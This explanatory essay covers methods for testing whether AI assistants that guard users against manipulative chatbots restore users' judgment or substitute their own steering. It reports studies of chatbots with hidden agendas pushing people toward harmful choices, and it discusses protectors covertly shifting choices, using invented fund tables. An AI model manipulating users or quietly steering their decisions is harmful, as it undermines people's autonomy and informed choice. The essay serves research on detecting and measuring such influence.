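# Influence substitution: testing whether an AI protector restores a user's judgment or replaces it

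## What influence substitution is and why it is easy to miss

Influence substitution is one way protection against manipulation can go wrong. An AI assistant helps a person avoid doing what a manipulator wants, but the person adopts the assistant's view instead of going back to thinking for themselves. The assistant then steers the decision in the manipulator's place.

The problem is now a practical one because many people take advice from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and these programs can steer them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who talked to a chatbot with a hidden agenda moved toward harmful choices far more often than people who talked to a neutral one. Some researchers have responded by adding a second system to protect the user. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak,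 Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that reads the conversation and privately advises the user, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that labels manipulative tactics as they occur. Both studies measured a large drop in the manipulator's influence.

Such a conversation has three parties. The *user* has a decision to make or a belief to form. The *attacker*, a human or an AI, tries to steer the user toward a hidden goal. The *assistant* is the AI that acts for the user and intervenes against the attacker.

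Researchers vary in how they use the terms for what the attacker does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses *persuasion* for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. It uses *manipulation* for persuasion that works by getting around or weakening the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers evidence and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most of their accounts by whether they stress trickery, pressure or bypassing reason.

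An assistant's advice is also persuasion, which is not wrong in itself. A user who hears the assistant's reasons, checks them and finds them good has formed their own judgment, even if it agrees with the assistant's. Influence substitution occurs when the user escapes the attacker's influence by adopting the assistant's conclusion without checking the reasons for it.

### Three explanations of a successful defence

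A resister is a user who met the attacker and did not do or believe what the attacker wanted. One explanation is that the assistant restored her judgment. In that case, the warning made her recognize the attacker's pressure and discount it, and she went back to weighing the options as she would have without the attacker.

She may instead have adopted the assistant's view. This need not feel like obedience. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, two researchers at the Wharton School, use the term "cognitive surrender" for the uncritical acceptance of an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes a person who "adopts that decision as their own without recognizing the transfer has occurred". If he is right, it won't help much to ask users whether they decided for themselves, since a user who surrendered would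 sincerely answer yes. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for human-like AI, puts the same concern as a question about authorship: is the decision the user's own? (The framework also uses the word "substitution", but for a slower process, in which a system takes over more and more of what a person used to do for herself.)

The remaining explanation is general distrust. The warning may have taught the user to trust nobody in the conversation, so that she rejects the attacker's false claims along with any true ones, and possibly the assistant's advice too. Research on misinformation gives some reason for concern. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) bases the finding in its title on three survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, which tested fact-checking,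 media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. It is less clear how serious the problem is. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, says that any intervention may produce some general scepticism, but that the effect could be an artifact of study design. It also cites a meta-analysis in which inoculation, which prepares people for misinformation before they meet it, improved their ability to tell true from false overall.

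A group of resisters will probably contain all three kinds of user, and one person may be a mix of them. So the practical question is how much of the measured success each explanation accounts for.

### An invented example with three funds

The numbers in the table are invented. Users all read the same fact sheet and must put their savings into one of three funds, X, Y or Z. The attacker wants them to choose X. The assistant warns them about the attacker and also favours Y, without adding facts to the sheet. Nobody pushes Z. The last two rows describe two possible worlds in which the same assistant defends users against the same attacker, with different results.

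| Situation | Fund X (attacker's) | Fund Y (assistant's) | Fund Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users alone | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Attacker, no assistant | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Attacker and assistant, world 1 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Attacker and assistant, world 2 | 25% | 60% | 15% |

Without the assistant, the attacker raises the share of X from 20 to 65 percent. The assistant lowers it by 40 points, to 25 percent, in both world 1 and world 2, so a researcher who counted only purchases of X would report the same success in both.

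The other two columns differ a great deal. In world 1, the choices are within a few points of what users choose alone. In world 2, twice as many users buy Y as would alone, and Z, the most popular fund among users choosing alone, has fallen to 15 percent, lower than under attack. To restore the pattern in the first row, 45 of every 100 users would have to switch funds under attack without help, compared with 5 in world 1 and 35 in world 2. So the assistant in world 2 has removed most of the attacker's gain but left most of the distortion in place.

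General distrust would produce a different pattern. Users who suspect every recommendation would avoid X and Y because somebody recommended them, and Z would gain regardless of its merits. That could push Z well above 50 percent. The result could also happen to resemble world 1, so a match with the first row is good evidence of restored judgment but not proof.

### Why the usual outcome measure cannot separate the worlds

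Studies of protection mostly measure one of two outcomes. For choices, researchers measure attacker success, the share of users who end up doing what the attacker wanted, as Wachowiak and colleagues did. For beliefs, they measure how far users shift toward the attacker's goal, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Smith and colleagues used this measure but add that a smaller shift is only one part of successful protection.

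Attacker success measures only whether users chose X. If 25 percent did, the other 75 percent can be split between Y and Z in any proportion without changing the measure, yet that split is the only information that separates world 1 from world 2. The problem is worse when users have only two options, because refusing the attacker's option then means choosing the other one. If the assistant recommends that other option, a user who thought it through and a user who did as the assistant said leave identical records, so even a full table of choices can't distinguish them.

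Belief shift can also miss influence substitution, because it measures only the net effect of everything that pushed on the user. Suppose two users both start at 40 on some claim. One sees through the attacker's arguments, gives them no weight and stays at 40. The other moves up 15 points because of the attacker's arguments and down 15 because the assistant said so, and also ends at 40. Both show a shift of zero, but the second user's belief now depends on two outside influences that happen to cancel, and it would move if either of them changed.

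Attacker success is still a useful measure because it shows whether the protector stopped the attacker, and a protector that doesn't do that has failed. But it doesn't show whether the user's own judgment or the protector's influence replaced the attacker's. A larger sample would estimate the rate more precisely without resolving this ambiguity.

### Random assignment, control conditions, factorial designs and interactions

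Separating the explanations requires experiments with the right comparisons. In *random assignment*, chance decides which participant gets which treatment. The groups are then alike on average in age, caution, trust in AI and every other trait, including those nobody measured, so a difference in outcome too large to be due to chance must come from the treatment. If users could choose whether to switch on a protective assistant, wary users might be more likely to do so, and their existing resistance would be wrongly attributed to the assistant.

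A *control condition* is the group that researchers use as the point of comparison. Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned 233 participants to a neutral agent, which served as the control, or to one of two manipulative agents. In scenarios about emotional matters, such as resolving a conflict, 42.3 percent of decisions moved to a harmful option with the basic manipulative agent, compared with 12.8 percent with the neutral agent. People sometimes change their minds for the worse without being steered, and if there were no control group, researchers would attribute all of those changes to the manipulative agent.

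The meaning of the difference depends on what the control group did. In Sabour and colleagues' study, the neutral agent still discussed the decision with participants and tried to be useful, so the study compares a manipulative adviser with an honest one. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the control group read information cards instead of chatting, but the researchers had selected the cards to favour one side. Both controls are reasonable for measuring what a manipulative chatbot adds, but neither group judged free of outside influence, which is the condition that the first row of the fund table represents.

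A *factorial design* varies two or more things independently, so that every combination occurs. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used one to study how people answer trivia questions in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They varied whether participants could get AI advice and whether money was at stake, which made four groups. In one of their experiments, with 843 participants, those without AI advice answered 28 percent of questions correctly when nothing was at stake and 27 percent when money was. Those with AI advice, most of it wrong, answered 11 percent correctly when nothing was at stake and 16 percent when money was.

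An *interaction* is the amount by which the effect of one factor changes with the level of the other. Here money lowered accuracy by 1 point without AI advice and raised it by 5 points with it, so the interaction is 6 points. Money improved accuracy only when participants had bad advice to ignore. Money also made participants decline to answer more often, by 9 points without AI advice and 6 points with it. That 3-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and Marcoccia and colleagues concluded that the two factors worked independently for this outcome.

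Research on protectors uses two factors, the attacker and the assistant, each either present or absent. This gives four groups of users, who have neither, only the attacker, only the assistant, or both. The interaction between the factors measures how much the assistant's effect on users depends on whether an attacker is present.

### Why the distinction matters when the assistant is right

An obvious objection is that if the assistant is honest and Y is a decent fund, the users of world 2 are better off than they were under attack, and perhaps better off than they would have been alone. People often defer to doctors and lawyers, and the Wharton article grants that deferring to an AI can be entirely rational when the AI is more accurate.

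Shaw and Nave's own data partly support the objection. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports experiments with 1,372 people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, in which Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI's answers were correct. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no AI, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the AI was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Taken at face value, those figures mean that access to the AI improves accuracy on average as long as the AI is right more than three times in eight, as most assistants would be on most questions.

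But the same two figures show that users have given up their own judgment. They follow the assistant, so whether they gain or lose depends on what it favours. In world 2 users buy Y because the assistant favours Y. Had it favoured a bad fund, many of them would presumably have bought that one, and attacker success would still have fallen by 40 points. A defence of this kind is only as good as the assistant's judgment on each occasion, and bias in the assistant's values could distort that judgment, a concern Wachowiak and colleagues raise about their own warden. It also gives attackers a new target, since misleading the assistant would mislead every user who follows it.

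This dependence is hard to see when the advice is good, because following good advice looks the same as thinking well. To avoid that problem, Marcoccia and colleagues asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which the model they used nearly always got wrong. A participant who followed it could therefore not be making sensible use of a reliable tool. In their first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6 percent. A later experiment, which also measured confidence, found that with no money at stake, AI access raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. Answering film trivia is very different from making a decision under pressure, and nobody in these experiments was trying to manipulate the participants.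 Still, if people stop saying "I don't know" this readily about a film, it would be surprising if they were more willing to say it when an assistant had just told them that someone was deceiving them.

A warning may make a user more likely to defer to the assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia's list of manipulative tactics includes making someone doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the influencer's advice. An assistant that tells a user a skilled manipulator has been working on her gives her a reason to doubt her judgment, and if it then recommends a fund, it also gives her advice to rely on. The effect on her could be much the same as that of manipulation, even if the assistant is entirely truthful and has no hidden goal.

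Feedback seems to help users notice an assistant's mistakes and adjust. According to the Wharton article, participants overrode wrong answers far more often when they were rewarded for accuracy and told immediately whether each answer was correct, although faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback were harder to persuade of an unhelpful assistant's false claims than of a helpful assistant's true ones, yet they trusted the unhelpful assistant just as much in the final trial. They resisted individual errors without concluding that the assistant was unreliable. Someone who buys a fund on an assistant's advice also lacks prompt feedback, since it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. She may never learn whether the person she was warned about was manipulating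 her.

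## What the user would have judged alone

To tell whether an assistant restored a user's judgment, a researcher has to know what the user would have decided without the attacker or the assistant. Nobody can observe this directly, because a user who has met them can't go back and make the same decision without their influence. Her unaided choice is a *counterfactual*, an outcome under conditions that did not occur.

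Statisticians handle counterfactuals by giving each person a set of *potential outcomes*, one for every condition she might have faced. Here Y(attacker, assistant) is a user's choice, with 1 for a party that is present and 0 for one that is absent. (This Y is unrelated to fund Y.) Y(1,0) is her choice after meeting only the attacker, Y(0,1) after meeting only the assistant, Y(1,1) after meeting both, and Y(0,0) after meeting neither. The distribution of Y(0,0) across all users is the attacker-free baseline, which in the fund example is 20 percent for fund X, 30 percent for fund Y and 50 percent for fund Z.

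An experiment shows only one of these four outcomes for each user. With random assignment, researchers can still estimate the baseline for a population, though not for a particular user. *Missing data and sensitivity analysis for binary data* explains, for clinical trials, that the average effect of a treatment equals the difference between two population averages, which researchers can estimate from different groups of people.

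### Four ways to estimate the baseline

The easiest estimate to get is the user's own rating from before the conversation, which reflects her tastes and knowledge. But it is a good estimate of Y(0,0) only if she would not have changed her mind on her own.

Ratings collected by Sabour and colleagues show how much can depend on that assumption. Participants rated four options on a 10-point scale before and after talking to an agent. In the financial scenarios, the average rating of the best option fell from 6.41 to 5.81 among participants who talked to the basic manipulative agent, but rose from 6.22 to 7.22 among those who talked to the neutral agent. The manipulation therefore lowered the rating by 0.60 points relative to the earlier rating, but by 1.60 points relative to the change after an honest conversation. The corresponding figures for the emotional scenarios are 0.17 and 1.20. A protector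 that returned the manipulated users to their earlier ratings would have looked like a complete success, yet their ratings of the best option would still have been well below those of users who had an honest conversation.

Earlier ratings have other weaknesses. People who give an extreme first rating tend to give a more moderate second one whatever happens in between. This is called regression to the mean, and it is also relevant to the results for DISARM. Asking for the first rating can also affect the second. Blackwell et al. note that questions before a treatment can prime people to see it differently, and that some studies have found priming effects lasting for weeks.

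A group that talks to nobody comes closest to the definition of Y(0,0). These users read the same fact sheet, spend the same amount of time and then choose. What a control group does in that time can affect its choices. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs one-sided cards to read, which makes one of their results for health supplements hard to interpret. People who talked to a model with a hidden goal, but no instruction to use manipulative tactics, were less likely to strengthen their initial preference than people who read the cards. The model may have been unpersuasive or the cards persuasive, and only a group that saw no advocacy could show which.

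In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a study of how chatbots change opinions on public policy, the control group talked to a chatbot about travel. These participants chatted with an AI and had time to change their minds, but heard nothing about the policies. A study of protection could likewise have its control group talk to a chatbot about something unrelated to the funds.

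Replacing the attacker with a neutral agent gives a third estimate. The clearest example is Sabour and colleagues' experiment, which split participants between financial scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each participant worked through three scenarios, for 699 decisions in total. Every scenario had one best option and three harmful ones. The manipulative agents earned 100 points for steering a participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and nothing for the best one. One of these agents also had a list of established psychological tactics. The table gives the share of decisions that followed each pattern.

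| Scenarios and agent | Participants | Moved to best option | Stayed with best option | Stayed with harmful option | Moved to harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 40 | 31.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 28.3% |
| Financial, manipulative | 38 | 5.3% | 9.6% | 23.7% | 61.4% |
| Financial, manipulative with tactics | 38 | 4.4% | 11.4% | 24.6% | 59.6% |
| Emotional, neutral | 39 | 28.2% | 37.6% | 21.4% | 12.8% |
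| Emotional, manipulative | 37 | 11.7% | 25.2% | 20.7% | 42.3% |
| Emotional, manipulative with tactics | 41 | 13.0% | 26.8% | 18.7% | 41.5% |

The last column includes switches from one harmful option to another. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 percent for the first two financial groups in that column, but the figures here match its results section and supplementary table.) A hidden goal alone affected these decisions about as much as a hidden goal combined with the tactics.

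The neutral rows are a doubtful estimate of what people would choose alone. Sixty percent of financial decisions changed during the conversation with the neutral agent, about half of them for the better. The study had no group that decided without an agent, so we can't tell how many of these changes the agent caused and how many came from further thought. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have had its own biases. It also acted as an adviser and had access to each user's personality traits, so its results are arguably closer to Y(0,1) than to Y(0,0). A benign agent is still useful in experiments that cross attacker and assistant, because comparing it with the attacker shows what the attacker's hidden goal adds to an ordinary conversation.

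The most demanding estimate is of what people would think after considering the question properly. Hewitt and colleagues took it from *deliberative polls*, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then the organisers survey them again. The change between the surveys shows how informed discussion changes opinion.

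Hewitt and colleagues used four such polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 American participants in total. The polls covered 65 proposals, about half on taxes, benefits, energy and voting and the rest on how chatbots should behave. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed one of the poll topics with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the others discussed travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion in the chats with that in the poll.

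The two tended to go in the same direction. The association was statistically significant for the proposals on national policy (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01), but there was no sign of it in the travel group. These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that the association is strong. Deliberation in the national policy polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while the chats left it about the same. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the chats, but the increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

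The study had no attacker and no protector, but a researcher could still use its standard to ask whether protected users move in the same direction as people who deliberate. That would work only for questions on which somebody has held a poll, and polls go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration for that reason. They also concede that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that all their data are American. In a later essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that they have to assume a different random sample would have reached broadly similar conclusions after deliberating.

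Deliberation also changes people, by design, so it can't show what they would have thought without it. For a test of influence substitution, the group that talks about something else is the best of the four because it hears no outside opinions on the question. The earlier rating is also worth collecting, because researchers can use it to sort users into subgroups before anyone has influenced them.

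### How much of the distortion the assistant removes

With a baseline in hand, a researcher can measure *recovery*, the share of the attacker's distortion that the assistant removed:

recovery = 1 − (distance from baseline with attacker and assistant) ÷ (distance from baseline with attacker only)

*Total variation* is a convenient distance for choices among a few options. The researcher adds up the absolute differences in each option's share between the two groups, then halves the sum because it counts every switch twice, as one option's loss and another's gain.

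In the fund example, the attack alone changes X by 45 points, Y by 15 and Z by 30, so the distance from the baseline is half the sum, or 45. With the assistant, the differences from the baseline are 5, 2 and 3 points in world 1, a distance of 5, and 5, 30 and 35 points in world 2, a distance of 35. Recovery is therefore 1 − 5/45, or 89 percent, in world 1 and 1 − 35/45, or 22 percent, in world 2, although attacker success is the same in both.

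Recovery is 100 percent when choices return exactly to the baseline, zero when the assistant has brought them no closer, and negative when it has moved them further away. Suppose the assistant cut purchases of X to 25 percent and everyone else bought Y. The distance from the baseline would be 50 points, more than under attack, and recovery would be −11 percent, even though the attacker had lost as many buyers as before.

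The result depends heavily on the baseline. If a researcher used a neutral agent instead of a group that talked to nobody, and that agent happened to like fund Y as much as the assistant does, its users might choose X, Y and Z in shares of 15, 55 and 30 percent. Recovery would then be 46 percent in world 1 and 70 percent in world 2, so the assistant that replaced users' judgment would score higher. This could realistically happen, because Hewitt and colleagues found hardly any difference between their six models in how they moved people's views. Choosing a neutral agent from a different company may therefore not help much.

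Chance also causes error. Total variation can't be negative, so when two groups have the same underlying preferences, random differences can only push it above zero. With 200 users in each group, two groups that both have the fund baseline's preferences would differ by about 5 points on average, which is the whole distance in world 1. If the attack barely works, the measure divides by a number close to zero, so the result means very little.

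### Matching totals can hide individual changes

Recovery compares groups, and a group can return to its baseline without its members doing so. Suppose 100 users end up with the baseline shares of 20, 30 and 50. Suppose also that 25 of them would have chosen Z on their own but bought Y because the assistant favored it, while another 25 would have chosen Y but bought Z because the warning made them suspicious of all recommendations. Recovery would be 100 percent, although half the users bought a product they wouldn't have chosen on their own.

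The distance between two groups gives only a minimum for the number of people whose choices changed. In world 1, at least 5 users in 100 chose something other than what they would have chosen alone. The table sets no useful maximum, because the same shares could arise if all 100 had changed their choices. Common sense about people makes that implausible, but the data are consistent with it.

If researchers record users' initial ratings, they can group users by whether they leaned toward fund X, Y or Z and calculate recovery separately for each group. Swaps between the Y and Z groups would then show up as low recovery in both, but swaps within a group would remain hidden.

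### Why comparing resisters is misleading

The question is how resisters came to resist, but comparing those who had the assistant with those who didn't may not measure the assistant's influence. In world 2, 43 percent of resisters without the assistant bought fund Y (15 of every 35), compared with 80 percent of those with it (60 of every 75).

But the assistant changes who resists. The 35 resisted the attacker without help, while the 75 include many people who would otherwise have given in. If those people already liked fund Y, its share among resisters would rise even if the assistant did no steering. Comparing only the resisters divides the data by something the treatment could have affected, which undoes the random assignment. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) warns against this.

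Coppock (2019) describes a study in which researchers emailed American election officials a question about voting. Officials answered 70.5 percent of the emails signed with a non-Latino white name and 64.8 percent of those signed with a Latino name. That comparison is sound. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, but this comparison can mislead because the name had already affected which officials replied. If the least friendly officials ignored only the emails with Latino names, the replies to Latino names would look friendlier than they should.

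A researcher can still learn something by classifying people by what they would do in each condition, a method called *principal stratification*. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* applies it to survival in a trial of remote care for older people. Some would survive with or without the treatment, some only with it, some only without it, and some in neither case. The treatment can't change a person's class, so comparisons within a class keep the benefit of random assignment, as *Hard, harder, hardest* notes.

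Here resistance takes the place of survival, and we assume that the assistant pushes nobody toward X. Everyone who resists alone therefore also resists with the assistant. In world 2, 35 users in 100 would resist anyway, and the assistant rescues another 40. With the assistant, 60 users buy fund Y. At most 40 of them are rescued users, so at least 20 must be among the 35 who would resist anyway. Only 15 of those 35 buy Y without the assistant, so it moves at least 5 users in 100 to Y who would have resisted X on their own.

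The argument is fragile because it assumes that the assistant drives nobody to X. A clumsy warning might annoy some users into doing the opposite. If as few as 5 in 100 reacted that way, the same totals could arise without the assistant changing the choice of anyone who resists in both conditions. Nobody can pick out the 35 among the 75 resisters, either. More generally, *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that such a class is an unknown part of the population, and that estimating effects within it takes assumptions no real experiment could prove false.

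Comparing whole groups with the baseline avoids these problems and gives a stronger result. Of users deciding alone, 30 in 100 buy fund Y, compared with 60 in 100 of those exposed to the attacker and the assistant, so at least 30 in 100 of the exposed users bought a fund they would not have bought alone. This conclusion requires only random assignment and samples large enough to make the proportions reliable.

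### What counts as the user's own judgment

So far "own judgment" has meant whatever the user would choose alone, which is open to dispute. Another standard is that a user judges for herself when she returns to the view she held before the conversation. This is simple, and the earlier rating measures it directly, but people often have good reason to change their minds. Kroner Dale and colleagues warn that rewarding models for keeping views the same might lead them to prevent changes that users want to make. With Sabour and colleagues' neutral agent, nearly a third of the financial decisions changed for the better, and all of those changes would count as damage under this standard. Someone else may also have strongly influenced the earlier view, for example through an advertisement the week before.

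Another standard is independence from the assistant's preference. A user meets it if she would have made the same choice whichever fund the assistant favoured. Researchers can test this by varying the preference at random, without deciding which fund is best. But the standard is too easy to meet, since a user who rolls dice to pick a fund or ignores every warning also meets it. It is also too strict in one respect. An assistant may favour Y because it has discovered hidden fees in X and Z. If it reports the fees and users then buy Y, their choice depends on the assistant's preference only in the harmless sense that both depend on the fees. An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the facts the same and changing only which fund the assistant says it prefers.

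Responsiveness to reasons seems to be the standard closest to what people care about. By this standard, a judgment is the user's own if it would change with the relevant facts but not merely because somebody wanted it to. She may then depart from both her earlier view and the baseline, provided she does so in response to reasons. Hewitt and colleagues defend deliberative polls on this ground, arguing that participants change their minds mainly by recognising reasons they endorse.

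Measuring it is much harder. A model might move people toward a good choice with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side, and Kroner Dale and colleagues admit that their benchmark would not detect this. Somebody also has to decide which reasons are relevant. An assistant that reports only the true facts in favour of Y can steer even a user who weighs each of them correctly.

Deferring to a good adviser seems to be a response to reasons in itself. If the assistant has chosen funds well in the past, its recommendation is evidence, and a user who ignored it to think for herself would be throwing evidence away. This limits what researchers can conclude from the recovery measure. Low recovery means that users ended up far from their unaided choices, but they may still have chosen well and sensibly. Where a study has a known best option, as Sabour and colleagues' did, researchers should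 report both recovery and how many users chose that option.

The reply applies only to users who have grounds for trusting the assistant on the question at hand. In world 2 the assistant added no facts to the sheet, so users bought more of Y on its word alone. A user who has just seen it expose a manipulator has some reason to think it is good at spotting manipulators, but little reason to think it is good at choosing funds.

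Reasonable deference also has testable limits. A user who follows the assistant because it is reliable should stop if she learns that the sellers of fund Y are paying for the assistant, or if its advice contradicts the fact sheet, whereas a user who has handed over the decision would keep following it. People may be slow to stop, since participants who received no feedback still trusted an assistant that was consistently wrong. However, reported trust may be a poor guide to how far people defer.

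## Crossing the attacker with the assistant

Comparing protected users with the baseline shows how far their choices have moved, but not whether the assistant or the attacker moved them. The assistant is the most obvious cause of the extra purchases of fund Y in world 2, but some of the extra buyers may have been reacting against the attacker's pitch for X, and might have ignored the assistant if nobody had pitched X to them. To find out, a researcher has to observe how the assistant affects users who are not under attack.

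### The four groups

A factorial experiment that crosses the attacker with the assistant can test whether the assistant restores users' judgment or replaces it. Users who meet neither are the baseline. Users who meet only the attacker show how much damage the attack does on its own. If they make much the same choices as the baseline group, the attack has failed and the experiment can't show whether the assistant protects anyone from it.

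In the group that meets only the assistant, there is no attack to undo, so any departure from the baseline is the assistant's own influence. This group is easy to leave out, because it seems odd to test a defence on people who don't need one. The assistant is meant for users who meet both the attacker and the assistant. Their choices combine the attacker's influence, the assistant's defence and the assistant's own steering, and the other three groups are needed to separate these effects.

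One recent study shows what is lost without the assistant-only group. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested an animated dog that barks when a classifier detects manipulation in a chatbot's message. The dog names the suspected tactic and asks the user to reflect. The study had 150 participants plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten fixed points. Participants without the dog went along with the chatbot 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.7 percent for those who had a version of the dog whose prompts they could dismiss. Yet the group with dismissible prompts was no better at flagging manipulative messages, and 80 percent of all participants flagged none.

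The barking may have helped participants resist manipulation without their being able to say why, or it may have made them turn down more suggestions of every kind. Every participant met the manipulative chatbot, so there is no group with the dog and an honest chatbot to help tell these explanations apart. The tasks included some choices at neutral points in the conversation, and comparing these across conditions would help a little, but for many participants the dog would already have barked.

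### The assistant's effect with and without an attack

For any one option, let P(attacker, assistant) be the share of users who choose it, using 1 and 0 as before. Then:

effect under attack = P(1,1) − P(1,0)

effect without an attack = P(0,1) − P(0,0)

interaction = effect under attack − effect without an attack

The table completes world 2 with an invented result for the assistant-only group. Its last three rows are in percentage points.

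| World 2 | Fund X (attacker's) | Fund Y (assistant's) | Fund Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Attacker only | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Assistant only | 12% | 63% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Assistant's effect under attack | −40 | +45 | −5 |
| Assistant's effect without an attack | −8 | +33 | −25 |
| Interaction | −32 | +12 | +20 |

The assistant raises the share of Y by 45 points when there is an attacker and by 33 points when there isn't. Most of its effect on Y is therefore not defence, since 33 of the 45 points occur even without an attacker. The other 12 points may not all be defence either, since a warning may itself make users more willing to defer.

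The results for fund X are more favourable to the assistant. The assistant lowers X's share by 40 points under attack and by only 8 otherwise, so most of that effect depends on the attacker. Without the assistant, the attacker raises the share of X by 45 points, from 20 to 65 percent. With the assistant, the attacker still raises it by 13 points, from 12 to 25 percent. The assistant in world 2 shields users from the attacker, and it also steers them to Y.

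This is why the interaction can't detect influence substitution by itself. Suppose the assistant in world 1 has no effect on users who aren't attacked, so its assistant-only group chooses X, Y and Z in the baseline shares of 20, 30 and 50 percent. Its effect on Y is then 13 points under attack and zero otherwise, so the interaction is 13 points, compared with 12 in world 2. The interaction measures how much of the attacker's effect on Y the assistant cancels, and both assistants cancel most of it. The two worlds differ in the assistant's effect without an attack, which is zero in world 1 and 33 points in world 2.

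The statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates worked out these formulas for agricultural field experiments, according to Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*. Fisher argued that researchers can learn about interactions only by testing one factor both with and without the other. Yates divided the interaction by two, partly so that an experiment would estimate it as precisely as the average effect of each factor. The interaction for fund Y would be 6 by his convention, so comparing studies requires knowing which version each one reports.

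Medical researchers often use the same design for a different purpose. Walwyn and colleagues describe a trial in which 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received a clot-dissolving drug, aspirin, both or neither. The researchers assumed that neither drug changed the other's effect, so they could use every patient to estimate a single average effect for each drug, called its *main effect*. *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines a factor's main effect for each individual as the difference between her average outcome with the factor and her average outcome without it.

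A protector that met this assumption would fail at its purpose, because a defence ought to do more when there is an attack. In world 2, the assistant's main effect on Y is 39 points, which matches its effect on neither attacked nor unattacked users. The main effect also weights the two groups equally, although most real users would presumably meet attackers far less than half the time. If 100 users in 10,000 met an attacker, the assistant in world 2 would keep 40 of those 100 from buying X and move about 3,270 of the other 9,900 to Y. The assistant-only group would therefore represent nearly everyone in ordinary use.

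### Examples from misinformation research

Misinformation researchers have run experiments of this kind for longer, with a written message in place of the assistant. van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, asked 2,167 people what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, before and after they read various messages. The attack was a real petition presented as evidence of widespread dissent. The simplest defence was a chart showing that 97 percent of climate scientists agree.

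Estimates fell by 9.0 points among people who saw only the petition and rose by 19.7 among people who saw only the chart. Among people who saw the chart and then the petition, estimates ended about half a point below where they had started, much like those of the control group, which solved a word puzzle. The chart had raised estimates and the petition had lowered them again. Without the chart-only group, the chart would have looked like a nearly perfect defence that returned people to their own view. The petition moved people about 20 points if they had seen the chart, twice as far as if they hadn't, perhaps because their estimates had further to fall. The chart raised estimates by 19.4 points relative to the control group but by only 8.5 relative to the petition-only group, an interaction of about −11. The chart was accurate, so its influence need not be objectionable, but it gave people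 no resistance to the petition.

van der Linden and colleagues also tested warnings about misleading tactics, which they added to the chart. With the more detailed warning, estimates still rose by 12.7 points after the petition. It is hard to say how much of this was resistance. The warning also repeated that scientists agree, and no group read it without the petition, so some of the gain could be further persuasion.

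*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports an experiment with all four groups and 392 Americans in total. The attack was again the petition. The defence was a warning that explained how advertisers use fake experts, with an old cigarette advertisement as the example. It did not mention the petition. Average estimates of scientific agreement were 54.5 percent with neither text, 44.5 with only the petition, 50.4 with only the warning and 51.6 with both. The warning therefore raised estimates by 7.1 points among people who read the petition and lowered them by 4.1 points among people who did not.

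That is roughly the desired pattern, because the warning cancelled the petition's effect without pushing people toward the conclusion it was protecting. The drop of 4.1 points could mean that a warning about fake experts makes people doubt real ones, but with about 98 people per group it could easily be chance. The interaction of 11.2 points also fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.069). The protection was clearer among strong supporters of free markets, whose beliefs the petition had affected most.

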